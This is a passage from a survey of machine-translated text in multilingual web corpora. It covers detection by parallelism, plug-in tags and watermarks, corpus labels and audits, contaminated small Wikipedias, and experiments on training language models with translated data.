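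Parallelism has a clear advantage over text-based classifiers, which Yemanberhan and colleagues found to be less accurate on translators missing from their training data. A tuple looks the same whether a rule-based system, a neural system or a language model produced it, provided that LASER can still match the sentences. The method needs a program like LASER that covers the language, but no labelled text in it. Merging the 10.9 billion ccMatrix pairs took about a day on one large server, though mining those pairs requires much more computing.

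The user must choose how many languages a sentence has to appear in before it is flagged. In the merged collection, a threshold of eight languages would flag 11.7% of the sentences, a threshold of five 27.4%, and a threshold of three 57.1%. A lower threshold catches more machine translation but also more laws, scripture and company websites that people translated into a few languages.

No threshold can separate machine translations from human ones when a text exists in only two languages. If a Swahili site machine-translates an English article and nobody else translates it, both versions have a parallelism of 2, as they would if a person had translated it. Tuples of two contain 42.9% of the sentences in the collection, and Thompson and colleagues can't say how many of these are machine translations. The method also misses translated pages whose originals are no longer online or were never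 crawled, and text that a model wrote directly in Swahili.

The false positive rate depends on the language. Thompson and colleagues did not try to determine which sentence in a tuple was the original. They think English was usually the source, because they found no signs of translation in the English articles behind their 100 sentences. This evidence is weak, since people are poor at recognising translations, and it covers only highly parallel opinion content. If they are right, a filter on English text would mostly delete native writing, much of it low quality. The same filter on Swahili would mostly delete translations, along with native Swahili that had been widely translated.

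A corpus builder could reduce these errors by judging whole pages. A single sentence that has matches in many languages may be a proverb or a chance match, but a page on which nearly every sentence exists in ten other languages is almost certainly one version of a multilingual text. Thompson and colleagues could not judge whole pages because ccMatrix contains isolated sentences, and they knew of no public collection that matched whole documents on this scale.

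### Traces of translation plug-ins

Plug-ins that translate websites often leave recognisable elements in the page's code. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, searched for these elements in pairs of web pages that appeared to be translations of each other, to estimate how much machine translation Google was collecting as training data. Among pages paired with English ones, plug-ins had produced 50.6% of the content for Tagalog, 44.5% for Hindi and 41.9% for Galician, the three highest shares.

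These figures are probably minimums for machine translation in that collection. Plug-in code is a direct sign of automatic translation, but text machine-translated elsewhere and pasted into a page would not contain it. Venugopal and colleagues measured only pages with an English counterpart, however, and they caution that the figures do not show how much of each language's web is machine-translated.

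The ParaCrawl team later saw a similar pattern. They told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for detecting common translation plug-ins remove most of the parallel text they collect in low-resource languages that popular MT systems support. This personal communication gave no figures, but it supports the parallelism study with evidence that does not depend on LASER or quality scores. Machines therefore probably produced most of the translated web text in these languages. The machine-translated share of all web text in these languages, including pages without a counterpart in another language, is much less certain.

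The University of Edinburgh's *cirrus scripts*, which process crawled pages for translation mining, use a list of tags often found on automatically translated sites, mostly WordPress sites with certain search-optimisation plug-ins. Bitextor's *warc2text* applies this list. Each rule gives a type of HTML element, one of its attributes and a text pattern. One rule removes every page with a "meta" element (an invisible description of the page) whose name is "translation-stats".

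Markup rules work in any language and for any translation system, since they ignore the text. They can also catch machine-translated pages that exist in only two languages, which parallelism can't separate from human translations. But they only work on a page's original HTML, so a corpus builder must apply them before extracting the text or be able to find the page again afterward. Bitextor can save each page's position in the crawl archive, which lets a builder check the HTML later.

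The rules detect only plug-ins on the list, so someone has to update it as new ones appear. Large sites with their own translation systems may leave no known tag. A tag also doesn't prove that every word on a page is raw machine output, because Transposh lets readers correct the automatic translation, and some plug-ins may put the same tag on the original page as on the translated versions. Neither project's description of the rules includes an error rate.

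Plug-in tags might be more useful for finding training examples than for filtering. The warc2text program can keep only the pages that match a rule, which would yield a large set of pages that are very probably machine-translated. Unlike the test sets that researchers build with today's systems, this set would include old translations as they appear on the web. A classifier's training data would then include output from some translators missing from the data used to train current detectors, though only translators that site owners used through plug-ins. Training would still require reliably native pages from similar sites for the other class.

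### Watermarks in the translations

A translation company can also make its own output recognisable. Venugopal and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted to keep Google's translations out of its training data to prevent a feedback loop.

Their watermark uses the fact that most sentences have several acceptable translations:

1. The system produces a ranked list of alternative translations for each sentence, 100 in the experiments.
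2. A secret function converts each alternative into a series of ones and zeros that looks random, with both equally likely.
3. The system publishes an alternative with many ones, unless its quality is too far below that of the best translation.
4. To check a document, Google applies the same function to its sentences and counts the ones.

If a document without the watermark yields *n* digits, the probability of at least *x* ones is

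p = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.5ⁿ, summed over *i* from *x* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to place *i* ones among *n* digits. The test treats the document as watermarked if p is below 0.05, so it should flag about 5% of unmarked documents by mistake.

Suppose each sentence gives eight binary digits and a document has 20 sentences, or 160 digits. Without a watermark, about 80 should be ones. A document with 90 ones has a p-value of about 0.07 and is classed as unmarked, while one with 100 has a p-value of about 0.001 and is classed as watermarked. A single sentence with six ones out of eight has a p-value of 0.14, so one sentence is rarely enough to detect a watermark. The French test documents averaged 30 sentences.

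A stronger preference for ones makes the watermark easier to detect but the translations worse. Venugopal and colleagues accepted a loss of 0.2 BLEU points. Within that limit, the best version of the method recognised 85% of the watermarked French text and over 90% of the Arabic, Hindi and Turkish.

Editing weakens this watermark because changing one word makes the function give the whole sentence an unrelated series of digits, about half of them ones. Correcting one word in every sentence therefore removes the mark entirely, even though almost all the text is still machine output.

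To limit the damage, Venugopal and colleagues applied the function separately to every run of three, four or five words. A 20-word sentence contains 51 such runs, and changing one word in the middle affects only 12 of them. But common phrases recur and always give the same digits, which makes the count less random. Within the same quality limit, this version recognised 77% of the French text and wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 7.5% of unmarked text in the four languages. The researchers measured this on unedited translations, so the 8-point drop comes from the switch to short runs. They did not test how much of the mark survives post-editing. Translating the text into a third language would remove the mark, because no run of words would survive.

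The main obstacle for corpus builders outside Google is that only someone with the secret function can check for the watermark. Each company's watermark also identifies only its own translations. The paper reports experiments but does not establish how much of Google's public output ever carried the watermark. The method could work for newer systems, since it only needs a choice between similarly good outputs, but it can't mark translations already online.

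Suppose a corpus has 4,000 native documents and 6,000 machine-translated ones, and half of the translations come from a company that watermarks its output. If the company checked the corpus for its watermark with a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 5%, it would find about 2,310 of its own 3,000 translations. It would also flag about 200 native documents and 150 translations by other systems. Removing everything it flagged would raise the native share of the corpus from 40% to about 52%. Most of the remaining machine translations would come from systems that don't use the watermark.

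Site owners sometimes have better information than any detector can provide. Transleti, another WordPress translation plug-in, counts machine-translated and human-reviewed passages separately for each language and never overwrites the reviewed ones. But it shows these counts in the site's settings, where a crawler can't read them. If plug-ins published the same information in the page's code, a corpus builder could separate raw from reviewed translation without a secret function or a trained classifier.

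## Corpus labels and human audits, from web crawls to small Wikipedias

Ready-made corpora usually omit the page code and the links to other language versions, so users can learn about machine-translated text only from what the builders deleted, labeled or checked by hand. Most builders have done little. FineWeb2 has no step for detecting machine translation. Google's team read samples from each language in MADLAD-400, its 2023 corpus. Reading samples can lead a team to drop a language or write a new filter, but it doesn't show which of the remaining documents are machine-translated.

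*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert et al., 2025) describes version 2.0 of the HPLT corpus, which covers 193 language varieties. Before Trafilatura strips out the page code, the pipeline removes pages whose HTML has tags or attributes that indicate automatic translation. A classifier then labels the remaining documents without deleting any. Burchell and colleagues concede that they removed machine-generated content, including MT, only to a limited extent because it is hard to detect.

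### A register for machine translation

Linguists have sorted web pages by register, or type of text. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) used one such collection, the Corpus of Online Registers of English, which contains nearly 50,000 texts. Its eight main classes are narrative, opinion, how-to, interactive discussion, informational description, informational persuasion, lyrical and spoken, with none for machine translation.

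The HPLT classifier, which researchers at the University of Turku developed, has 25 registers in nine main classes, one of which is "machine translated". Unlike the other eight, which describe a text's purpose, this class describes how the text was made, so a machine-translated hotel advertisement belongs in two classes. The classifier can assign both because it scores each class separately and applies every label whose score passes a threshold.

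The Turku researchers fine-tuned the encoder XLM-RoBERTa on hand-labelled web pages in five languages. Experimenters who run sentences through translation systems themselves know which text is machine-translated, but these annotators had to judge by how each page looked. The classifier therefore learned to detect the signs of machine translation that readers notice, and fluent translations that the annotators took for ordinary text became training examples of the other classes.

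Burchell and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy as a micro F1 score, which pools all the classes:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of correct labels the classifier assigned, *FP* the number of wrong labels it assigned, and *FN* the number of correct labels it missed. The average was 77% on the five training languages and 66% on eleven others.

The pooled score depends very little on how well the classifier detects machine translation, because the machine-translated class is small. Suppose 1,000 pages have one correct label each and 33 are machine-translated. If the classifier assigns 1,000 labels and gets 770 right, including 25 of the 33, its F1 score is 77%. If it gave those 25 pages a wrong label instead, it would miss every machine-translated page and still score 74.5%. To filter with this label, a corpus builder needs the label's own recall and false-positive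 rate in the language concerned.

### What 3.3% could mean

At a threshold of 0.4, the classifier gave 3.3% of HPLT 2.0's English documents only the machine-translated label. Another 23.6% received multiple labels, which may include the machine-translated one, so the total share with that label could be from 3.3% to 26.9%.

The share of documents that really are machine-translated depends on the unknown error rates, through the same kind of correction as for ParaCrawl's native text:

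true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) / (MT recall − false-positive rate)

If the classifier finds 80% of machine-translated pages and wrongly labels 3% of the others, a labelled share of 3.3% implies a true share of 0.4%. If it finds 20% and wrongly labels 0.5%, the same labelled share implies a true share of about 14%. These rates are hypothetical, but both pairs are plausible given how detectors performed on English in controlled tests.

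The figure also covers only the pages left after the HTML filter removed those with known plug-in code. Much of the multilingual text on the web was probably written first in English, so the share may be much higher in other languages.

Oepen and colleagues retrained the classifier for HPLT 3.0 and labelled documents in 104 languages. If they tested it on the same 16 languages as the old version, the accuracy of the labels is unknown for the other 88, which include most of the low-resource languages. Their paper lists the most common registers for selected languages but not the share of documents labelled as machine-translated, which users can calculate from the released data.

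The classifier labelled 84% of the Nepali documents as narrative, a class that includes news reports, along with 81% of the Odia and 77% of the Somali ones. If each document counts once, at most 16% of the Nepali documents can have the machine-translated label alone. This limit is weak evidence of how much of the text is machine-translated, because a translated news story that reads well enough would probably get only the narrative label. The high narrative share may therefore reflect a lot of news and little machine translation, or translated news that the classifier didn't detect.

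Even a rough label can be useful. Burchell and colleagues publish the classifier's scores along with the labels, so users can set their own thresholds, and they suggest filtering out the machine-translated class as future work. A user could also ask native speakers to read a few hundred of the documents with the highest machine-translated scores to see how often the label is right in that language. Measuring recall would take more work, because someone would also have to look for machine translations among the documents without the label.

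### What native speakers find when they read the data

Corpus builders check their data by having people read samples. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) made this common practice with *Quality at a Glance*, an audit of 205 language-specific corpora from five large public collections. At least 15 of the corpora contained no usable text, and in a significant fraction fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. The problems were worst in low-resource languages. The auditors sorted sentences into categories such as wrong language, not language at all, and incorrect translation. They had no category for machine translation, so a fluent machine-translated sentence would have counted as correct.

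Burchell and colleagues inspected HPLT 2.0 in 22 languages that members of the team spoke. For each language, they read 50 random documents from each combination of source (Internet Archive or Common Crawl) and crawl period (2012–2014 or 2017–2020). They marked about 10% of the texts as unnatural on average, and up to 30% in some languages.

The share in newer Common Crawl data was only about half that in the other three groups. The researchers attribute this to a change in 2017, when Common Crawl began to favour sites that are well connected to the rest of the web, which helps its crawler avoid spam. If machine-translated pages are mostly on poorly connected sites, the change would have reduced their share too. A trend across snapshots could then come from changes in how the crawler chose its pages or in how much machine translation is on the web.

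For HPLT 3.0, native or fluent speakers read between 50 and 1,000 documents in each of 23 languages, an average of 348 per language. The "unnatural" category included very obvious machine translation, as well as word lists for search engines and pages that were mostly boilerplate. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for some of the languages.

| Language | Unnatural | In the wrong language |
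|---|---|---|
| English | 0–5% | 0–1% |
| Yoruba | 0–5% | 4–11% |
| Galician | 0–5% | 0–3% |
| Asturian | 2–8% | 19–31% |
| Bosnian | 3–8% | 66–75% |
| Spanish | 5–10% | 0–1% |
| Croatian | 7–14% | 6–12% |
| French | 10–21% | 0–1% |
| Japanese | 13–23% | 0–1% |
| Serbian | 6–27% | 0–6% |
| Czech | 24–30% | 0–1% |

In the table, low-resource languages do not have the highest shares of unnatural text. They should if auditors reliably caught machine translation, because they have less native text and worse translation systems. Yoruba, a West African language, has at most 5%, while Czech has at least five times as much. The HTML filter may have removed the worst pages in smaller languages such as Galician, where plug-ins had produced much of the translated text in Google's 2011 data. But the unnatural category includes spam and boilerplate as well as machine translation, and different people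 judged each language.

Two people read the Czech sample. One marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and the other 1%. Oepen and colleagues attribute this to the fuzzy definition in the guidelines and say that naturalness is subjective. The combined estimate is around 27%, which implies that the stricter reader judged about four-fifths of the documents:

0.79 × 34% + 0.21 × 1% ≈ 27%

If the two readers had divided the work the other way round, the published figure would have been about 8%. The 24–30% interval is narrow because it covers only the error from sampling documents, not the much larger error from the choice of reader. For most languages, nobody can tell how large that second error is.

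This makes it hard to use such judgments to test a detector. Suppose a detector flags 30% of Czech documents. Every flag could be correct by the first reader's standard, but at most 1 in 30 could be by the second reader's. Readers also disagree about simpler questions. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) reports relatively low agreement among people assigning ordinary registers to web pages, partly because many pages don't clearly belong to one register, or to any.

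Controlled tests have reliable labels but cover only the systems and texts researchers picked, while audits cover real web pages but depend on what readers notice. Clearer guidelines would narrow the gap between the two Czech readers but would not help much with fluent output, which people in several experiments could hardly distinguish from human writing. An audit can therefore give a rough lower limit on the amount of machine translation in a corpus, if it counts machine translation separately from spam, which the HPLT audits did not.

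### Text in the wrong language

Auditors agree much more readily on which language a text is in, and these are their clearest findings. Most of HPLT 3.0's Bosnian corpus is Serbian. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin script, but the language identifier had no class for Latin-script Serbian, so it labeled most of these documents Bosnian and some Croatian. The web addresses support this, since 34% of the Bosnian documents come from Serbia's .rs domain and only 15% from Bosnia's .ba.

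The Asturian corpus often contains Spanish. In HPLT 2.0, 31% of the Asturian texts that human reviewers read were in another language, compared with 11% for Scottish Gaelic and 7% for Norwegian Nynorsk. For version 3.0, the team trained the language identifier on more Asturian data. The share of Asturian texts in another language is now between 19% and 31%, so it may have improved a little or not at all.

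Other small languages may be worse off, although nobody read samples of them. When the HPLT team ran language identification on each segment separately, only 2% of segments in the Sicilian corpus were identified as Sicilian and 76% as Italian. In the Lombard corpus, 4% were identified as Lombard. These percentages are rough because automatic identification is less reliable on short passages and closely related languages.

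Text labeled with the wrong language is a separate problem from machine translation, but it makes machine translation harder to detect. A classifier that learns "native Bosnian" from this corpus will learn mostly Serbian and might flag real Bosnian as foreign. If developers train a translation system on the same data, its Bosnian will drift toward Serbian, and readers who find its output online will struggle to tell whether a page is badly translated or mislabeled.

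### When people translated nearly everything

In up to 25 HPLT 3.0 corpora, many of them for African languages, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites. The share is 98% for Chokwe and Kamba, 93% for Sango and nearly 100% for Bemba. The most frequent phrases in several of these corpora are names for God, Jesus and Jehovah, and in Tswana and Pedi they include the local term for Jehovah's Witnesses.

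Religious organisations have long employed people to translate scripture and related literature, so most of this text is probably human translation. Several of the methods described so far are likely to mistake it for machine translation. A classifier that responds to translationese would probably flag nearly everything in these corpora, and so would a filter based on multi-way parallelism, because the same texts exist in hundreds of languages. Deleting what they flag would leave almost nothing. Machine translation is not the main reason a Chokwe corpus has so little native text.

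Machine-generated spam also shows up in phrase counts. The Icelandic word for "prostitutes" occurs about 7 million times in HPLT 3.0, although Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers. "Slot online" is the most frequent gambling phrase in the Indonesian data, with 33 million occurrences, and the name of a betting site occurs 20 million times in North Azerbaijani. Oepen and colleagues treat such phrases as signs of low-quality text. Icelanders are unlikely to have written most of the pages behind the Icelandic count. Those pages could plausibly come from automatic templates or machine translation, and a phrase count can't distinguish the two. But counting phrases takes minutes, needs no labelled data, and can help a native speaker find the pages most worth reading.

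### How small Wikipedias fill up with machine translation

Wikipedia is the other main source for small languages. In seven HPLT 3.0 corpora, it supplied at least a quarter of the documents:

| Language | Documents from Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Santali | 85% |
| Ligurian | 76% |
| Kashmiri (Arabic script) | 46% |
| Esperanto | 40% |
| Asturian | 33% |
| Sanskrit | 31% |
| Occitan | 25% |

Machine translation in a Wikipedia edition matters more when the edition makes up more of the corpus. If half of an edition were machine-translated, about 42% of a corpus like the Santali one would be machine-translated, compared with about 12% of one like the Occitan. Nothing suggests that half of the Santali edition is machine-translated, but volunteers have estimated shares of that size for other editions.

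In *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025), Jacob Judah reported that volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias said between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Judah also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine-translated text.

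These figures are rough. The volunteers were estimating, and people worried enough to talk to a journalist may not be typical. The two numbers also measure different things, since a page that contains some machine-translated text may be mostly human writing. But regular editors have information that readers of a random web sample lack. They see articles arrive, often several in an hour from someone who doesn't speak the language, and they can check that person's other contributions.

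The Greenlandic edition is the most thoroughly documented case. Kenneth Wehr, a German who took over its management, told Judah that his first task had been to delete almost everything. Wikimedia's Language Committee later agreed to close the edition, and *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives its reasons. Only one or two of the roughly 60,000 speakers of Greenlandic, an official language, had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-generated text, at first from experimental Greenlandic translation software and later from tools like Google Translate, was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

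The committee's account also shows layers of old machine translation building up in a single small source, as Thompson and colleagues inferred for the web at large. Unlike a crawl, Wikipedia keeps every version of every article with its date and the contributor's name. Text from before the first Greenlandic translation program cannot be machine-translated, even if a detector flags it. Dates cannot rule out machine translation in later text, but the early text could give corpus builders native, or at least human-written, examples in languages that have no other reliable ones.

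Closing an edition also doesn't remove its articles from existing corpora such as FineWeb2.

Wikimedia's own translation service, MinT, has made machine translation available in more small languages. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* (2025), MinT started in July 2023 and supports more than 200 languages. More than 70 of them had no support from the other services, and 27 had no Wikipedia yet. Machine-translated contamination can now reach these languages too. One of MinT's models is NLLB-200, whose output Yemanberhan and colleagues included in their detectors' training data, so detectors of that kind should cover at least one of the translators that Wikipedia editors use.

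### Damage that translation did not cause

A Wikipedia can also be full of bad text for reasons other than translation. The Cebuano edition, in a language of the Philippines, is one of the largest in the world, with about six million articles. A program by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson wrote most of them by inserting facts about species and places from databases into fixed sentence patterns, with no source text to translate. The resulting Cebuano is grammatical but repetitive, with a tiny vocabulary. A measure such as the type-token ratio would make it look extremely simplified, which is one of the supposed signs of translation.

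In 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written thousands of articles in the Scots Wikipedia, largely by respelling English or swapping in words from a dictionary. The articles follow English grammar word for word, which is what interference looks like, so a translationese classifier would probably flag them. A native speaker would certainly call them unnatural. The text is bad Scots, but a corpus builder would be wrong to record it as machine translation, because a person wrote it.

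Someone who only wants clean training data should probably remove all three kinds of text, whatever their cause. The cause does matter for estimating the feedback loop, in which model output returns to the training data. Neither the Cebuano nor the Scots articles came from a translation model, so counting them as machine translation would exaggerate the loop.

### Fluent translations with invented facts

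Language models have introduced a different fault by adding errors that were not in the original articles. Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media reported that Wikipedia editors found such errors in AI translations, restricted a number of contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, and adopted new policies. Holwerda (2026), in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes the report and, drawing on more than 15 years as a professional translator, argues that translation needs a far deeper understanding of both languages and cultures than software developers assume.

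Older translation systems tended to produce broken sentences, which a reader can spot without seeing the original. An invented date or name in a fluent sentence can only be found by comparing the translation with its source, so a detector that looks for translationese or a native speaker who judges naturalness would have no reason to flag it. Quality estimation might catch it because it uses the source, and Wikipedia translations are among the few whose source is usually easy to find.

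According to the University of Edinburgh's account, English Wikipedia prohibits unedited machine translation but permits it as a first draft for a human editor. The restrictions on paid translators suggest that the rule depends on how carefully that editor checks the draft. These restrictions also apply where there are enough volunteers to notice a problem, investigate it and agree on a policy. The Greenlandic edition had only one administrator to do this.

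### Why the average can look good

The best large-scale evidence is far more favourable to machine translation. Zhu and Walker (2026), in *The AI Democratization Paradox*, studied what happened after Wikipedia added Google's neural system to its Content Translation tool in January 2019. The rollout affected more than 100 language editions, but at different times and to different degrees, so they could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change where the new system became available with the change where it did not.

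Suppose, using invented numbers, that monthly translations rise from 100 to 263 in editions with the new system and from 100 to 110 in editions without it. The design assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, so the editions with the system would have reached about 110 translations without it. The effect of the system is then 263/110 = 2.39, or 139% more translations than expected.

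Zhu and Walker's estimate is also 139%. They found no loss of quality or readership and credit the new system with 12.3 million additional page views over two years. Editors used it partly to fill gaps, translating biographies of women at twice the rate expected from the existing content.

The largest editions gained three to four times as much as mid-sized ones and more than ten times as much as the smallest, and the effect in sub-Saharan Africa was minimal. The share of translations from English rose from 68% to 81%.

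This is compatible with the Greenlandic and African cases, because an overall result mostly reflects the editions that receive the most translations. Suppose one large edition adds 10,000 translated articles, of which 2% are bad, and ten small editions add 100 each, of which half are bad. Across all eleven editions, 700 of 11,000 new articles are bad, or 6.4%, even though the rate in each small edition is 50%.

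Zhu and Walker's explanation of the benefits suggests why small editions would do worse. Before the new system, a translator needed to know both the subject and the target language. With it, someone who knows the subject can produce a draft and leave the corrections to a native speaker. A large community has people to make those corrections, but a community with few editors may be overwhelmed. In the Greenlandic edition, no native speakers were correcting the drafts.

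The two kinds of evidence also cover different text. Zhu and Walker examined translation after Google's system was added to Wikipedia's official translation tool. Text that people translate elsewhere and paste into an article doesn't pass through that tool, and it may account for much of what the volunteers complained about. The Greenlandic committee named experimental translators and Google Translate as sources but didn't say how the text reached the site.

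The new articles can also differ from native text even if their quality rating is unchanged. Toral found that post-edited translations are simpler than human ones and closer to their source language, and a good encyclopedia article can have both traits. Corpus builders can ignore these traits in a large language, where Wikipedia is a small part of the data and native text is plentiful. But in the seven languages where Wikipedia supplies at least a quarter of the documents, even a careful translation programme would change what a model learns as normal usage.

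Classifiers for translationese work best on familiar source languages, so it helps that a growing share of translations come from English. If about four-fifths of the translations made with the tool come from English, a detector trained only on translations from English could cover most of them. It still couldn't tell an edited translation from a raw one, but for recent articles the version history can often help by showing whether anyone changed the text after it was first published.

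## Training experiments: what translated text does to a model

Audits can count the translated articles in a corpus but can't show whether they change what a model learns as normal usage, so researchers test this by training models. They keep the model's design and the amount of text fixed, vary where the text comes from, and give every finished model the same tests.

### Translated text in place of native text

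Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small English models on text machine-translated into English from 24 languages. The text came from FineTranslations, a dataset that some of the FineWeb2 researchers made by translating FineWeb2's non-English web documents with the language model Gemma 3 27B. Each model had 125 million parameters and was trained on either 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text. As a native baseline, Kunz trained models on equal amounts of English web text.

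She measured perplexity on native English and grammatical accuracy on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is correct, such as "The key is on the table" and "The key are on the table". A model gets a pair right when it gives the correct sentence lower perplexity, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the baseline and five of the 24 languages.

| Training text | Perplexity on news, 1 GB | Perplexity on web text, 1 GB | Grammar, 100 MB | Grammar, 1 GB |
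|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native English | 11.75 | 15.25 | 67.1% | 75.4% |
| Translated from Swedish | 14.21 | 20.96 | 67.7% | 74.4% |
| Translated from Tamil | 14.09 | 25.19 | 67.5% | 73.5% |
| Translated from Swahili | 13.28 | 22.62 | 66.0% | 72.8% |
| Translated from Arabic | 13.53 | 23.53 | 65.1% | 70.9% |
| Translated from Javanese | 15.40 | 24.68 | 65.3% | 69.0% |

At 1 GB, no translated corpus matched native text on grammar or on any of the four perplexity tests. Five languages had less than a gigabyte available. The other 19 averaged 72.4% on grammar, 3.0 points below the baseline. At 100 MB the same 19 averaged only 1.4 points below it, and the models for Swedish, Tamil and Northern Sámi scored slightly above it. The penalty for translated text therefore grew as the corpus grew, at least over this range. (Kunz's running text gives the native scores as 66.2% and 76.0%, slightly different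 from her results table, but the gap widens either way.)

The one-point gap between Swedish and native text at 1 GB might shrink or grow in another training run. The overall ranking is harder to attribute to luck, because if translation made no difference, the native model would come first among these 20 models on a given test about one time in 20.

Translation may not explain the whole perplexity gap. The web test text came from the same collection as the baseline's training text, which favours the baseline. The translated documents also cover different subjects. Kunz counted 45,654 personal names in a sample translated from Telugu and 24,694 in an English sample of the same size. BLiMP tests grammar, which depends less on subject, so its scores are better evidence that the translated language itself affected the model.

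Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, also translated in the more usual direction, from English into Hindi and Gujarati, with a translation model called IndicTrans2. They trained models of 28 and 85 million parameters on the translations and compared them with models trained on ordinary web text in the same language. They then tried two remedies:

1. A small model that had learned only from ordinary web text scored each translated document, and the researchers dropped documents with high perplexity.
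2. They continued training on extra web text equal to 10% of the original amount.

Afterwards they fine-tuned every model on a set of language-understanding tasks. The table gives average scores.

| Training text | Hindi | Gujarati | English (translated from Hindi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 77.60 | 79.95 | 76.87 |
| Translated text | 74.26 | 77.65 | 71.84 |
| Translated and filtered | 76.63 | 79.55 | 74.60 |
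| Translated and filtered, plus 10% web text | 77.52 | 80.23 | 75.83 |

In Hindi, the filter closed about 70% of the gap, and both remedies together closed nearly all of it. In English, both together closed about 80%. The English gap that was hardest to close was on CoLA, a task in which the model judges whether sentences are acceptable. The model trained on web text scored 40.3 and the best model trained on translations scored 35.8, which fits Kunz's results on grammar.

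The filter worked by separating clumsy translations from smooth ones. It did not have to detect machine translation, because every document it scored was machine-translated. A corpus builder could use such a filter on a crawl, but it would also drop native text that the small model predicted poorly, such as slang or poetry.

### Which translations do the most damage

Kunz compared the 24 languages to see which properties of a translated corpus predict the resulting model's scores. She measured vocabulary richness by the type-token ratio, the source language's similarity to English using a database of syntactic features, and translation quality by chrF, which counts the character sequences that Gemma's translations share with human ones. The table shows the correlations. Lower perplexity is better, so a negative correlation with it is good.

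| Property | Perplexity, 100 MB | Perplexity, 1 GB | Grammar, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary richness | −0.56 | +0.06 | −0.32 |
| Similarity of source language to English | −0.11 | −0.42 | +0.61 |
| Translation quality | −0.84 | −0.86 | small |

Vocabulary richness predicted perplexity for the small corpora but not at 1 GB, perhaps because even a repetitive corpus of that size contains enough variety for such a small model. Translation quality predicted perplexity very well at both sizes but hardly predicted how well models learned grammar. Training on text from better translation systems should therefore help models predict native writing more accurately, but may not improve their grammar.

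Similarity to English was the only property that clearly predicted grammar performance, and its effect was strongest on agreement between words, such as subject and verb. But the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.32 when Kunz used the languages' ranks instead of their scores, so a few languages probably account for much of the effect. Swedish, a close relative of English, did best on grammar, but Tamil and Telugu, which are unrelated to English, came second and fourth.

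Doshi and colleagues also found that the source language matters. Their small English models scored 70.93 when trained on native text. With both remedies applied, models trained on translated text scored 70.25 when the source was Hindi and 62.32 when it was Gujarati. The researchers suggest that the system translated Gujarati less well, or that Hindi web pages already contain more English words, which would make them easier to translate.

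Kunz also tested each model on the other models' training text. Models were slightly better at predicting text translated from languages similar to their own source language (the correlation between similarity and perplexity was −0.25 at 100 MB). The "dialects" that Koppel and Ordan found in human translations therefore also appear in machine translations, and the models learn them.

Kunz regards her results as close to an upper bound on the quality of translated training data. Machine translation into English is better than into Swahili, so a Swahili model trained on machine translations would probably be harmed more than her English models were. The bound is less certain for the smallest languages in her study. Some of FineWeb2's Swahili pages may be old machine translations of English ones. Gemma would have translated these back into English, so the resulting model would be harmed by two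 rounds of translation, one of them by a much weaker system.

### When translated text wins

*MultiSynt/MT* used three kinds of system to translate 155 million English documents that had received the highest scores from a quality classifier. Two were versions of Tower+, a language model specialised for translation, with 9 and 72 billion parameters, and the third was a family of small neural systems, mostly from the OPUS-MT project. The study then trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The native baseline was HPLT 2.0, the web corpus that Burchell and colleagues built.

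On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on OPUS-MT translations reached the native models' final benchmark score after about 28 billion tokens, 72% fewer than the native models used. After 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher than the native models. Results on other tests were more mixed.

| Test | Better training text |
|---|---|
| Multilingual benchmarks, five languages | Translated, by about 15% |
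| Fluency of the model's writing, judged by a language model, five languages | Translated, or equal |
| Fluency of the model's writing, judged by people, six languages | Native in five, translated in one |
| Completing Norwegian idioms | Native |
| Quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster | Native |
| Norwegian versions of two English question sets | Translated, late in training |
| Norwegian test suite as a whole (33 task configurations) | Native |

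The two fluency tests disagree, and neither is conclusive. The language-model judge compared continuations of only 100 sentence openings per language. The human evaluation collected 482 judgments, from 243 for Swedish to 20 for Spanish, and the researchers call the pattern across languages preliminary.

The idiom result makes sense because English documents contain English idioms, and when a translation system turns one into plain Norwegian, the model can't learn the equivalent Norwegian idiom from it. The quiz result makes sense for a similar reason, since English web pages seldom discuss Norwegian television or local history, and translation can't add that information. Newer translation systems may handle idioms better, but they would still be translating English pages about English-speaking places.

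### Good documents or good translation

The 15% gain can't be credited to translation, because the source documents also differed in quality. The models trained on translations learned from the best English documents, while the native models learned from web text that had passed a looser filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on ordinary native text scores 40 on a benchmark, that selecting native documents equally strictly would raise the score to 48, and that translation lowers it by 2 points. A model trained on the translated corpus would then score 46, 15% more than with ordinary native text, even though translation did harm. The researchers note that the gain may come entirely from the better source documents.

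Quality filtering can help without any translation. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), German models trained on quality-filtered web text did better on common-sense tasks than models trained on the unfiltered text. The experiment also tested filters trained on translated examples. A filter trained on translations from a small, weak system gave no improvement, while one trained on better translations performed as well as a filter trained without translated text.

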